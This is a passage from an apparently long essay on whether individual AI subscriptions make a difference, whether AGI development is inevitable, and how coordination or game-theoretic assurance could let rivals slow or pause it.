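His example of a small chance is voting. Suppose a voter in a close American state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting is then twice the average benefit to each of them. An unselfish person therefore has good reason to vote if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

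Parfit argued that effects too small to notice can still matter. He imagined a thousand thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If effects that nobody notices didn't count, nobody would have a reason to pour, and the men would go thirsty. Parfit thought this conclusion was plainly wrong. He also pointed out that someone who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand people by two seconds each, which adds up to over half an hour.

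Parfit also described a case in which the cart holds only a thousand pints and is already full, so another pint would run down the drain. He agreed that a latecomer then has no reason to add hers. The zero-effect form of the argument amounts to the claim that AI labs already have all they can use from the public, so one more person's contribution adds nothing.

Parfit later changed his mind about why people should contribute when the cart isn't full. In 1984 he had suggested asking whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that this was a mistake and that the effects of single acts are enough. He added that the effect of one more act can differ from the average. Each extra contribution may do less than the one before, and above some level it may do nothing. Money for AI research could well follow this pattern,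 since a lab presumably pays for its most promising experiments first.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers cases in which most acts have no effect. For example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so 24 of every 25 purchases change nothing and the other makes him order a new crate. A customer who doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order has a one in 25 chance of causing the production of 25 chickens, so on average she causes one. More generally, if n people act, with a total harm of B and a total benefit of g, each act brings a benefit of g/n and has a 1/n chance of triggering the whole harm. The expected value of each act is therefore g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever B is larger than g.

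Labs also buy in large amounts. Suppose a lab orders another $10 billion data centre each time its expected revenue rises by $10 billion. A $240 subscription then has about one chance in 42 million of triggering an order. Almost every subscriber would have no effect on the lab's orders, but on Kagan's reasoning each one adds an average of $240 to the lab's spending.

### Buffers between the buyer and the producer

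Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that Kagan's reasoning is invalid because it treats every purchase as equally likely to be the one that changes production. He imagined a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. But someone who knows the sales history knows that one more purchase has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000, so the expected number of extra shirts printed because of it is close to zero.

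Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops throw some meat away, wholesalers hold spare stock, and ranchers set the size of their herds mainly by the land and money they have. This slack absorbs the effect of one customer's decision before it reaches the farm. He makes the same argument about electricity. Turning off the lights at home lowers the bill, but the drop in demand is too small for the power station to detect.

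Critics reply that businesses base their buffers on expected sales. If a shop always keeps 10% more than it expects to need, lower sales eventually shrink the buffer too. Customers also rarely know as much as the T-shirt buyer about how close the threshold is.

That last point matters a great deal for AI because demand is changing so fast. Budolfson's printer had sold about the same number of shirts for years, whereas ChatGPT's audience grew by about half in less than a year. Neither a subscriber nor the lab can therefore tell how close sales will be to the level that triggers the next order. If forecasts could be wrong by $10 billion and orders come in steps of $1 billion, Kagan's assumption that any fee could be the one that triggers an order is a fair approximation.

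AI has a different kind of buffer, though, because a company with a queue of customers, such as Anthropic, can replace a departing subscriber at once. Philosophers call this pre-emption, which means that an act makes no difference because something else would have had the same result. Venkatesh notes in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that much of the recent literature has been about whether an act can be so small that it makes no expected difference. Pre-emption is a separate problem, because even a billion-dollar fee could have no effect if another customer stood ready to pay it.

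While the queue lasts, the claim that one person's choice has no effect is close to correct for this month's revenue, but less convincing for next year's. Each person who leaves shortens the queue by one, and a lab considers unmet demand when deciding how many chips to order. Because Anthropic orders capacity so far ahead, a cancellation may take longer to have an effect.

Investors' money is a buffer too, and probably the largest. But *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best arguments for one person's inefficacy often apply equally to everyone who might realistically join her. If investors would make up for the loss of one subscriber, they might also make up for the loss of a million. In that case the million have no more reason to leave than the one does, and there is no puzzle about how a group can make a difference when no single member does.

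The more common opinion, that one subscription changes nothing although all of them together change a great deal, is harder to defend. Budolfson quotes an argument by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that what a group achieves is the sum of what each member adds in turn. If a hundred million cancellations would cut a lab's spending by $10 billion, the average cancellation cuts it by $100, so they can't all cut it by zero. The opinion holds only if the first few million cancellations would do nothing and no more people than that will ever cancel. Both could be true, but they are forecasts about investors and the public, and a person can't establish them by pointing out how small her own contribution is.

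The expected effect of one subscription on AI spending is therefore probably above zero but below the average effect per subscription. The effect will be smallest at a lab with a long waiting list, a rich parent company or more offers of investment than it can use.

### Helping, and taking part

Some philosophers think the search for an expected effect is unnecessary. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the assumption that an act can help bring about an outcome only if it makes a difference to whether the outcome happens. Many people vote because they think it helps get their candidate elected, though they don't expect their own vote to decide the result. Nefsky agrees with them that a vote can make real progress towards electing a candidate, even if the result would have been the same without it.

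She thinks some contributions are superfluous, like water poured into a full cart, and she wants to separate those from useful ones without asking which of them makes the difference. She also thinks the resulting duty is loose. People should avoid driving or flying enough of the time, but it is usually a mistake to ask whether one particular drive was wrong. For AI, this would mean that a worried person ought to limit their use over the years but needn't feel guilty about any single prompt.

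In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects to this account because it isn't obvious what a person's help is for if the outcome will be the same without it. The account also doesn't make clear how strong a reason to help is. Somebody with one free evening should spend it where it is likely to do more good, and comparing the options seems to bring expected effects back into the argument. Nefsky's view at least explains why an AI user who hopes for a mass movement might join before it is large enough to achieve anything. It is less useful to someone who is confident that no such movement will form.

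Another answer is that taking part in a harmful system can be wrong whatever effect one's own participation has. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) examines this argument separately from arguments about making a difference. He considers whether universities should ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI because of its energy use, its treatment of low-paid workers and its risks to privacy. He doesn't discuss AGI, but the arguments have the same structure.

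De Fine Licht accepts the inefficacy argument even for an institution with thousands of users. Companies build general models for everybody, so they would probably build them whether or not one university took part. In reply to Parfit's objection, he says that a single university's effect on the climate is practically zero. He thinks it plausible that Harvard or MIT could influence other universities, but not that most universities could. Universities acting together could make a difference, because AI companies want them as customers and as a source of recruits.

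He has two main objections to the argument that a university should avoid AI because using it means taking part in a harmful system. The first is that the harms come from how particular companies behave and aren't built into the technology, so a university could use AI while pressing the companies to behave better. The second is that a rule against taking part in any harmful system would also forbid computers, which contain minerals from destructive mines, so a university that applied it consistently could hardly function.

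The objection about computers is weaker for someone whose concern is AGI. Buying a laptop supports the AI industry a little, but paying a frontier lab does so much more directly, and a person can draw a line between the two. The other objection is also weaker here. Better pay for data workers would remove one of the harms de Fine Licht discusses, but a lab that treats everyone well is still trying to build AGI, so buying from it would not satisfy someone who objects to that aim.

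A deeper problem with appealing to complicity is that it may depend on effects after all. Budolfson points out that if a purchase doesn't increase a company's income, it is hard to say that the buyer supports the company. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) makes a related point about the claim that a person should add her pint to the cart to do her part in relieving the men's thirst. If the pint is useless, it isn't clear that adding it counts as doing her part. If she does her part merely by expressing concern, she could hold up a banner and keep the water. Similarly, a person who wants only to express opposition to AGI could do so publicly and keep paying for ChatGPT. To explain why she should cancel in particular, she needs some reason to think that cancelling helps.

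Still, people care about their own part in things for reasons other than results. Bowman, for example, refuses to pay but expects no direct effect, so it would be strange to call the refusal a miscalculation. This kind of concern gives one person a reason to abstain, but no grounds for expecting AI to slow down.

### Paying to make up for it

Some people who think their subscriptions do a little harm keep them and donate. When GPT-4 was new, one ChatGPT subscriber expected to pay OpenAI $480 over two years and decided to give $240 each to MIRI and to GovAI, a research centre that works on AI policy. The subscriber thought OpenAI was reckless but found its models very useful for research, and argued that if everyone who worried about AI gave up the models, they would be at a disadvantage in work that might make AI safer. The maker of the 87-cent model also planned to donate a dollar for every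 dollar spent on Claude.

Offsets look cheap because the AI safety field is so much smaller than the industry. By the model's figures, a $240 donation would fund the whole safety field for between 76 seconds and about four minutes, while a $240 subscription funds the industry for 0.08 seconds. The comparison favours the donor only if the safety money is reasonably well spent. When the ChatGPT subscriber announced the donations, someone at GovAI replied that a lack of funds was likely to limit its hiring. MIRI's staff had indicated that money was less of a constraint for them.

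One objection is that an offset may not cancel anything. Paying to plant trees removes the same gas that a car emits, but a subscriber who pays for AI policy research doesn't take back the money she gave to OpenAI, and the lab still trains its next model. She is betting that the research lowers the danger by more than her fee raised it. Another objection is that people don't usually think a donation makes a wrong act acceptable. This objection is weaker against a subscription than against a serious crime, because on most estimates the subscription does very little harm.

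Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with what they give, object that offsetting makes no sense as a way to choose a charity. They argue that a person should give all the money she has set aside for donations wherever it will do the most good, and that her use of ChatGPT has no bearing on where that is. The ChatGPT subscriber thought this a decent point but replied that an offset makes people notice harms they would otherwise ignore. The subscriber added that a public, costly promise shows others that someone takes the problem seriously, which may help them act together.

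The answer about promises is the better of the two, and it changes the purpose of the donation. The donation's value no longer depends on matching the fee, so the amount need not be 87 cents or a dollar. A promise can influence other people only if they hear about it, and one that persuades ten of them could matter more than the donor's own subscription.

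## The view that no one can stop AI development

People who publicly promise to offset their AI use hope that others will join them. The inevitability thesis holds that someone will build AGI whatever anyone decides, so it would make no difference in the end even if everyone joined. This goes much further than the inefficacy argument, which concerns only one user among a billion.

"Inevitable" can mean three different things when people apply it to AGI. It can mean only that AGI will arrive eventually if civilisation lasts long enough, which is compatible with a ban that holds for 200 years. It can mean that AGI will arrive by a given date, such as 2035, in which case no ban could hold for even ten years. Or it can mean that AGI will arrive in the form companies are now working towards, as autonomous agents that replace most workers. Evidence that AGI will come eventually isn't evidence that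 a law couldn't delay it by a decade, though people often argue as if it were.

Supporters of the thesis also tend to treat four separate arguments as one: that people always build what they can build, that discoveries don't depend on any particular team, that rivals can't risk holding back, and that AGI will eventually become so cheap to build that no one can prevent it.

### If a technology is possible, someone will build it

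Sam Altman told a reporter in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb, according to a New York Times profile that the NZ Herald (2023) republished. Taken literally, the remark is false, because people leave many possible technologies unused. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in ancient times, but steam mills came many centuries later.

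The economist Heilbroner (1967), who knew about Hero's engine, argued more carefully in *Do Machines Make History?* that technologies arrive in a fixed order, so no society can build hydroelectric plants before it has mastered steam. His evidence was that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700), and that scientists can roughly predict what will be possible decades later. He explained the order by saying that people must first know enough and their industries must be able to make the parts. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder because metalworking was too crude.

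Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, a society doesn't have to take the next step. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop technology, and he noted that rewards and policies affect what they develop. France and England had interchangeable parts before America did, but the system took hold only in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner thought technology looked like an outside force mainly when markets drive it and public control is weak. On that account, if people can't steer AI today, it is because they lack the institutions to do so, which they could build.

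Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them. A ban on AGI alone would not end scientific development, so the conjecture would still apply. Bostrom reasons that progress elsewhere keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. For example, after another century of progress in computers and brain science, a small group might do in secret the AGI work that now takes a large company.

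Bostrom also explains how the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop a capability they could reach, even though research in general continues. The second would happen if a permanent ban on AGI worked, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that no such ban could last is assuming what they need to prove. The conjecture also includes no dates, and Bostrom allows that people can reach some capabilities sooner by funding one field rather than another.

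### The technology tree

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of inevitability. Its writers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

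Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, because inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites and isolated societies arrive at the same ones. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies, although their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years. GPT-4 is a modern example of an invention that came soon after its prerequisites. They estimate that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

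Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim about banning technologies. They accept that people can restrict a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and that a ban on one like human cloning, whose benefits would take many decades to arrive, may last a generation. But they argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues argue that machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused advanced AI would soon fall far behind.

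In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies with similar knowledge often make different choices. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used carts, though people could have pushed them. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a handcart offers no overwhelming advantage. Drago mainly objects that they can always answer this way. If they take the fact that people gave up a technology as proof that it wasn't decisive, no example could count against their rule.

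The complaint is fair about past technologies but less fair about AI, because AGI would clearly meet their condition. The rule therefore predicts that attempts to prevent AGI will fail, and a ban that lasted for generations would show that the rule was wrong. A bigger weakness is that there is little evidence for the rule, since few technologies have offered an advantage as large as the one Barnett and colleagues expect from AGI. Their best example is nuclear weapons, which many countries could have built but have not.

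Barnett and colleagues argue that no one can stop AGI, but their argument leaves room for slowing it, since they write that barriers will "only delay the inevitable". Drago thinks people's choices have already changed AGI's arrival date by decades. Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. "Decades" is probably an overestimate, since other companies had similar chatbots in 2022. Still, if people's choices can bring AGI forward, they can also delay it.

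### Whether someone else would make the same discovery

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. At least six men claimed to have run the first electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). If AI research works this way, a lab that gives up changes very little, because another team will soon make the same discoveries.

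A list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted both kinds, which suggest that for about 2% to 3% of scientific papers, someone else independently made the same discovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. So for most discoveries, nobody else would have quickly found the same thing if the original discoverer hadn't.

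Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins made almost 50 times as many submissions for the most popular group of proteins as for the typical group. Clancy calculates that an important idea with a 10% chance of rediscovery each year has only a 12% chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that more than one person had described a workable idea or tried to build it for 105 of them, and that more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded for 72. Many well-funded teams already consider AGI an important goal, so it probably belongs with these inventions.

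Even so, the pattern depends on how many investigators work on a problem, and people can change that number. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Thousands of people investigate AGI because companies pay them to. A law or a collapse in funding could send many of them to other work, though the knowledge would remain.

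Cost is another reason for doubt. Bell and Gray could work on telephones with modest resources, but a frontier lab needs tens of billions of dollars, which few companies or governments can raise. High costs don't rule out duplication, since several countries paid for atomic bombs. But only the United States has landed people on the Moon, and Drago cites that programme as one that advanced technology generations sooner than normal economic incentives would have. Sponsors repeat an expensive project when they expect enough from it, and investors and governments currently expect a great deal from AGI.

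AI labs also share conditions in a way that Bell and Gray did not. They compete for the same investors, buy chips from a few suppliers and often answer to the same government. If five labs each had an independent 40% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If one lab gave up, the chance would still be 87%. But if a chip shortage or a law cut every lab's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall to 23%. Multiple discovery is a good reason to think that one company's withdrawal would achieve little, but it doesn't show that a measure affecting every company would fail.

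### Why rivals keep building

A company or country may want everyone to stop and still build AGI because it expects its rivals to continue. Suppose two sides, A and B, each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. If only one side builds it, that side gains 6 points from its lead and the other loses 6. Each project also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both sides would lose 40 points each, so it lowers each side's expected result by 4 points. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

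| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −8 by building and −10 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get −8 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had built. This is the same collective-action problem as the garden, but with two players and higher stakes.

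The result depends on the numbers. A side gains 6 points by building and loses 4 through the added risk of disaster. If each project raised the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage points, the loss would exceed the gain, and each side would do better by holding back whatever the other did. If a disaster took away 600 points instead of 40, an added risk of just over 1 percentage point would be enough.

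Oblinger, in an online essay arguing that nobody can stop AGI, is less hopeful that knowing the risk would lead people to stop. He thinks companies and nations give up profit or power only under extreme pressure, which people apply only when they are nearly certain of disaster. He points to climate change, where decades of warnings have slowed the damage without stopping it, and to AI researchers who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% and still want AGI. The table shows that a side that counts the whole loss from a disaster can have reason to stop without being nearly certain of it. Oblinger may still be right about actual leaders, who may doubt the estimates or care more about their position next year than about a later disaster.

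Competition between companies fits the table fairly well. A lab that holds back can lose customers, researchers and investors to those that don't. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, says people inside labs commonly reason that if they don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. A lab that believes its own project is safer than its rivals' sees less risk in building, so its concern about safety can become another reason to race. But companies in one country share a government that could forbid all of them to build at once, so competition between them doesn't show that nobody can stop them.

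The argument is stronger for the United States and China because no government has authority over both. Unless an agreement changes their incentives, each has reason to fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead. The race also supports a claim about timing better than technological determinism does, because two rivals that both want to be first will spend more and move faster.

However, the size of the prize is partly a matter of belief. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that believing AGI will transform society creates pressure to reach it first. In the example, leaders who thought a lead was worth 3 points instead of 6 would have no reason to race. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects more generally that determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thinks a better coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop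 and in what order. That is possible, but coordination would have to improve before someone builds AGI, and the race shortens the time available.

### Falling costs and models that anyone can copy

A ban on AGI might work while only a few companies can afford to build it and fail once many more can. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and better chips make that computation cheaper. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today, the computation needed to match it falls by two-thirds every year, and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. An equally able model would then cost about $13 million to train after three years and $700,000 after five. Inspectors would have to watch universities and small businesses as well as the largest companies.

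Open-weight models spread ability faster still, because someone else has already paid for the training. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had measured a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

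Other measurements put open-weight models further behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a UK government institute had found a gap of four to seven months. FutureSearch reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, eight months behind. An earlier analysis, *how far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

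Even a ten-month lag between closed models and publicly available ones is short for anyone hoping to stop AI for decades. Nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copies of it. If every lab stopped training tomorrow, the public would still have models about as good as the best closed ones from several months earlier.

But a follower four months behind the leader wouldn't necessarily reach AGI four months after the leader stopped. Followers save money by copying the leader's work, and once they caught up, they would have to pay for their own research. Staying at the frontier has become more expensive, while the cost of matching older abilities has fallen. The companies that run the largest data centres have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

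Oblinger thinks the remaining advances towards AGI probably won't need large training runs or huge collections of chips, which are the easiest things to monitor. The labs are spending as if he were wrong. Even if he is wrong now, falling costs might eventually allow a project small enough to hide to build AGI. A halt to frontier research would slow the fall in costs, because the algorithms that cut costs come from experiments that also need computing power. Falling costs are a strong reason to expect any ban to get harder to enforce every year, but they don't show that it would fail by a particular date.

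### Whether AGI has to take its present form

Barnett and the other Mechanize founders argue that even the form of advanced AI is fixed. They think that in the long run, companies that replace workers with AI agents will beat companies that only give workers better tools, although many people hope for the tools instead. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without anyone present.

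The history of electricity suggests that the same science can lead to different machines. *technological inevitability* (2008) describes the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that the basic discoveries behind electric power could be applied in several ways, and that social conditions helped determine which applications people built. Drago gives the example of solar and wind power, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but which governments and investors supported until they could. He wants people to give the same support to AI that keeps workers useful, and to do it soon, while workers still have money to spend on it.

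Barnett and colleagues reasonably answer that renewable energy succeeded because it became a good substitute. A kilowatt-hour of solar electricity does the same work as one from coal, but an assistant that needs a human to work with it doesn't do the same work as an agent that can work alone, so subsidies might have to continue indefinitely. Their argument is strongest for jobs like cleaning, where customers care mainly about the result and the price. It is weaker where customers want a person to do the job or the law requires one.

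The form AI takes also includes who owns it, what safeguards it has and what people allow it to do, and none of the arguments for inevitability settles these. Two countries with the same computers could both have AGI, but one might let it run companies while the other required a person to approve its decisions.

### Whether talk of inevitability makes itself true

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of inevitable AGI serves the labs' interests. Companies attract investment by saying that AGI is close. Governments can also use the belief that another company will build AGI if one doesn't as an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI. The institute also doubted that AGI was near. Progress since then has weakened those doubts, but its argument about the labs' interests doesn't depend on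 them.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found this view in US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, a senior vice-president at the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes a subtler version in an essay by Altman. He described how people went from learning to "melt sand" for computer chips to creating AI, in a way that makes a long series of human decisions look like a natural process.

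An argument can be useful to someone and still be correct. Nvidia's sales are a good reason to check what Dally said, but they don't show that he was wrong. Critics have interests too. Drago co-founded an AI company and, like Mechanize, wants talented people to build the kind of AI he prefers.

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. But Barnett and colleagues aren't contradicting themselves, because they think automation is certain and want its medical cures and wealth sooner. By recruiting engineers, though, they imply that engineers can affect when automation arrives, so engineers who refuse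 such jobs might delay it.

The charge that predictions of inevitability can make themselves true is more damaging than the charge of self-interest, because it bears on whether the thesis is correct. Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if legislators don't restrict AI because they believe no restriction could work, AGI may arrive as the labs predicted. The legislators' decision would then be part of the cause, which contradicts the thesis that their decision could make no difference.

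It is hard to tell how often this happens. Blumenthal's remark fits the charge, but a senator can conclude that a pause won't happen because too few colleagues would vote for it, without being persuaded by Nvidia.

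## The view that organised people can slow or stop it

If believing that nobody can stop AGI helps bring it about, people who reject that belief may be able to hold AGI back. The AI researcher Katja Grace made an early and detailed case for trying to slow AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She noticed that people who feared AI would kill everyone were willing to spend decades designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She thought they should hold both plans to the same standard.

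Grace counts several things as slowing AI. Investors could put less money into the field, which would slow all of it. Researchers and funders could switch from the riskiest work, such as training very large models, to other projects. Developers could also halt one kind of work until they are confident that it is safe, and the halt would be permanent if they never are. People can begin without a treaty. A scientist can turn down a job, a government can limit the supply of chips, and a lab can publish less of what helps its rivals. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues similarly withheld nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

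One of Grace's replies to the claim that all this is hopeless is that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine is the better example because regulators deliberately held it back. People merely neglected penicillin, whereas some of the world's richest companies are pursuing AGI as hard as they can. The vaccine still differs from AGI in that no government feared a rival would use it to gain dominance.

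She also argues that coordination doesn't require every government to sign one agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it is bad for them, and if AGI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough. If the danger is less clear, stigma could still keep talented people out of the field, just as almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street because it would look odd, even though many people find them attractive. Countries with similar worries could also pass similar laws separately. Habits like these can slow a field by shrinking it, but they are much less likely to stop AGI, because a few determined engineers with enough chips might still build it.

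Grace accepts that people probably can't avoid AGI forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She thinks even that delay could be very valuable, because safety researchers would keep working and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who fears the delay would be short. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer than that. Both could be right, because Grace was imagining a society turning against a technology rather than just two labs stopping.

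Garrison Lovely made a similar argument in a 2025 Guardian article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable*. He thinks people drive technological development and have deliberately changed its direction before. He was responding to effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose manifesto compares technology to an engine that nobody can stop.

Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that people should not build AGI until they are far more confident that it is safe. When he wrote, he didn't think a halt to all frontier work was feasible or quite justified yet, and he proposed that people first agree on which warning signs should trigger a global pause. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a pause achieves more the closer AGI is, and that a pause that achieves nothing makes the next one harder to arrange. But Sharpe also notes that an industry close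 to AGI has more momentum, and that a company that breaks the pause has less work left to reach AGI.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress, though he says he doesn't want to halt it. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn so little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

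### When holding back becomes the better choice

In the race between two sides described earlier, each does better by building AGI whatever the other does. Grace thinks this is the wrong picture if AGI might destroy its builder too. In one of her examples, building costs 1 point and each side has 10 points to lose. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. If they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's 10 points. The expected results are as follows, with A's first:

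| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building. So A does best by doing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to hold back if it is sure that the other will.

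The payoffs in the table determine how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is −10(1 − q) from holding back and −q − 6(1 − q) from building. Holding back is better only when q is above 0.8, so two sides that both want to stop will race if each is only 70% sure the other will hold back.

Which game the two sides are in depends on p, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, so when p is below 45%, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. When p is above 90%, each does better by holding back, again regardless of the other. Between 45% and 90%, they are in an assurance game, where each does better by doing the same as the other.

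Grace invented these numbers to illustrate the point, and she notes that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times what a research project costs. If each side counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 points, the assurance game begins at a risk of only 0.9%. At a 10% risk, holding back is worthwhile for a side if there is just an 8% chance that its rival will do the same. Warnings might therefore work, because people who come to see building AGI as a probable loss need less trust in their rivals before they stop.

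However, a larger loss doesn't change the 90% figure, because Grace assumes that a second project adds no danger. Once a rival is certain to build, a side that holds back faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. If two projects are much riskier than one, a side may have reason to hold back even if its rival has joined the race.

Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a side that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning the race. The rival is also somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Full investment in safety is still the best choice in this example, because half the benefit of that work passes to the rival, and making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning with less safe AI. The result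 depends on the rival actually using the safety research, which a company in a hurry might not do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the assumption that racing is always a side's best choice, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities each dragging a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can. The neighbours' effort is not evidence that the horse contains treasure. Likewise, the labs may have misjudged whether racing is worthwhile, though people often cite their behaviour as evidence that it is.

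Some lab leaders have described preferences that fit an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions why it would be so hard. She doubts that Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk, who are among those who say they are caught in the race, would fail to arrange a mutual pause if they really wanted one. She also questions whether the obstacle is that they have no way to contact China's leader.

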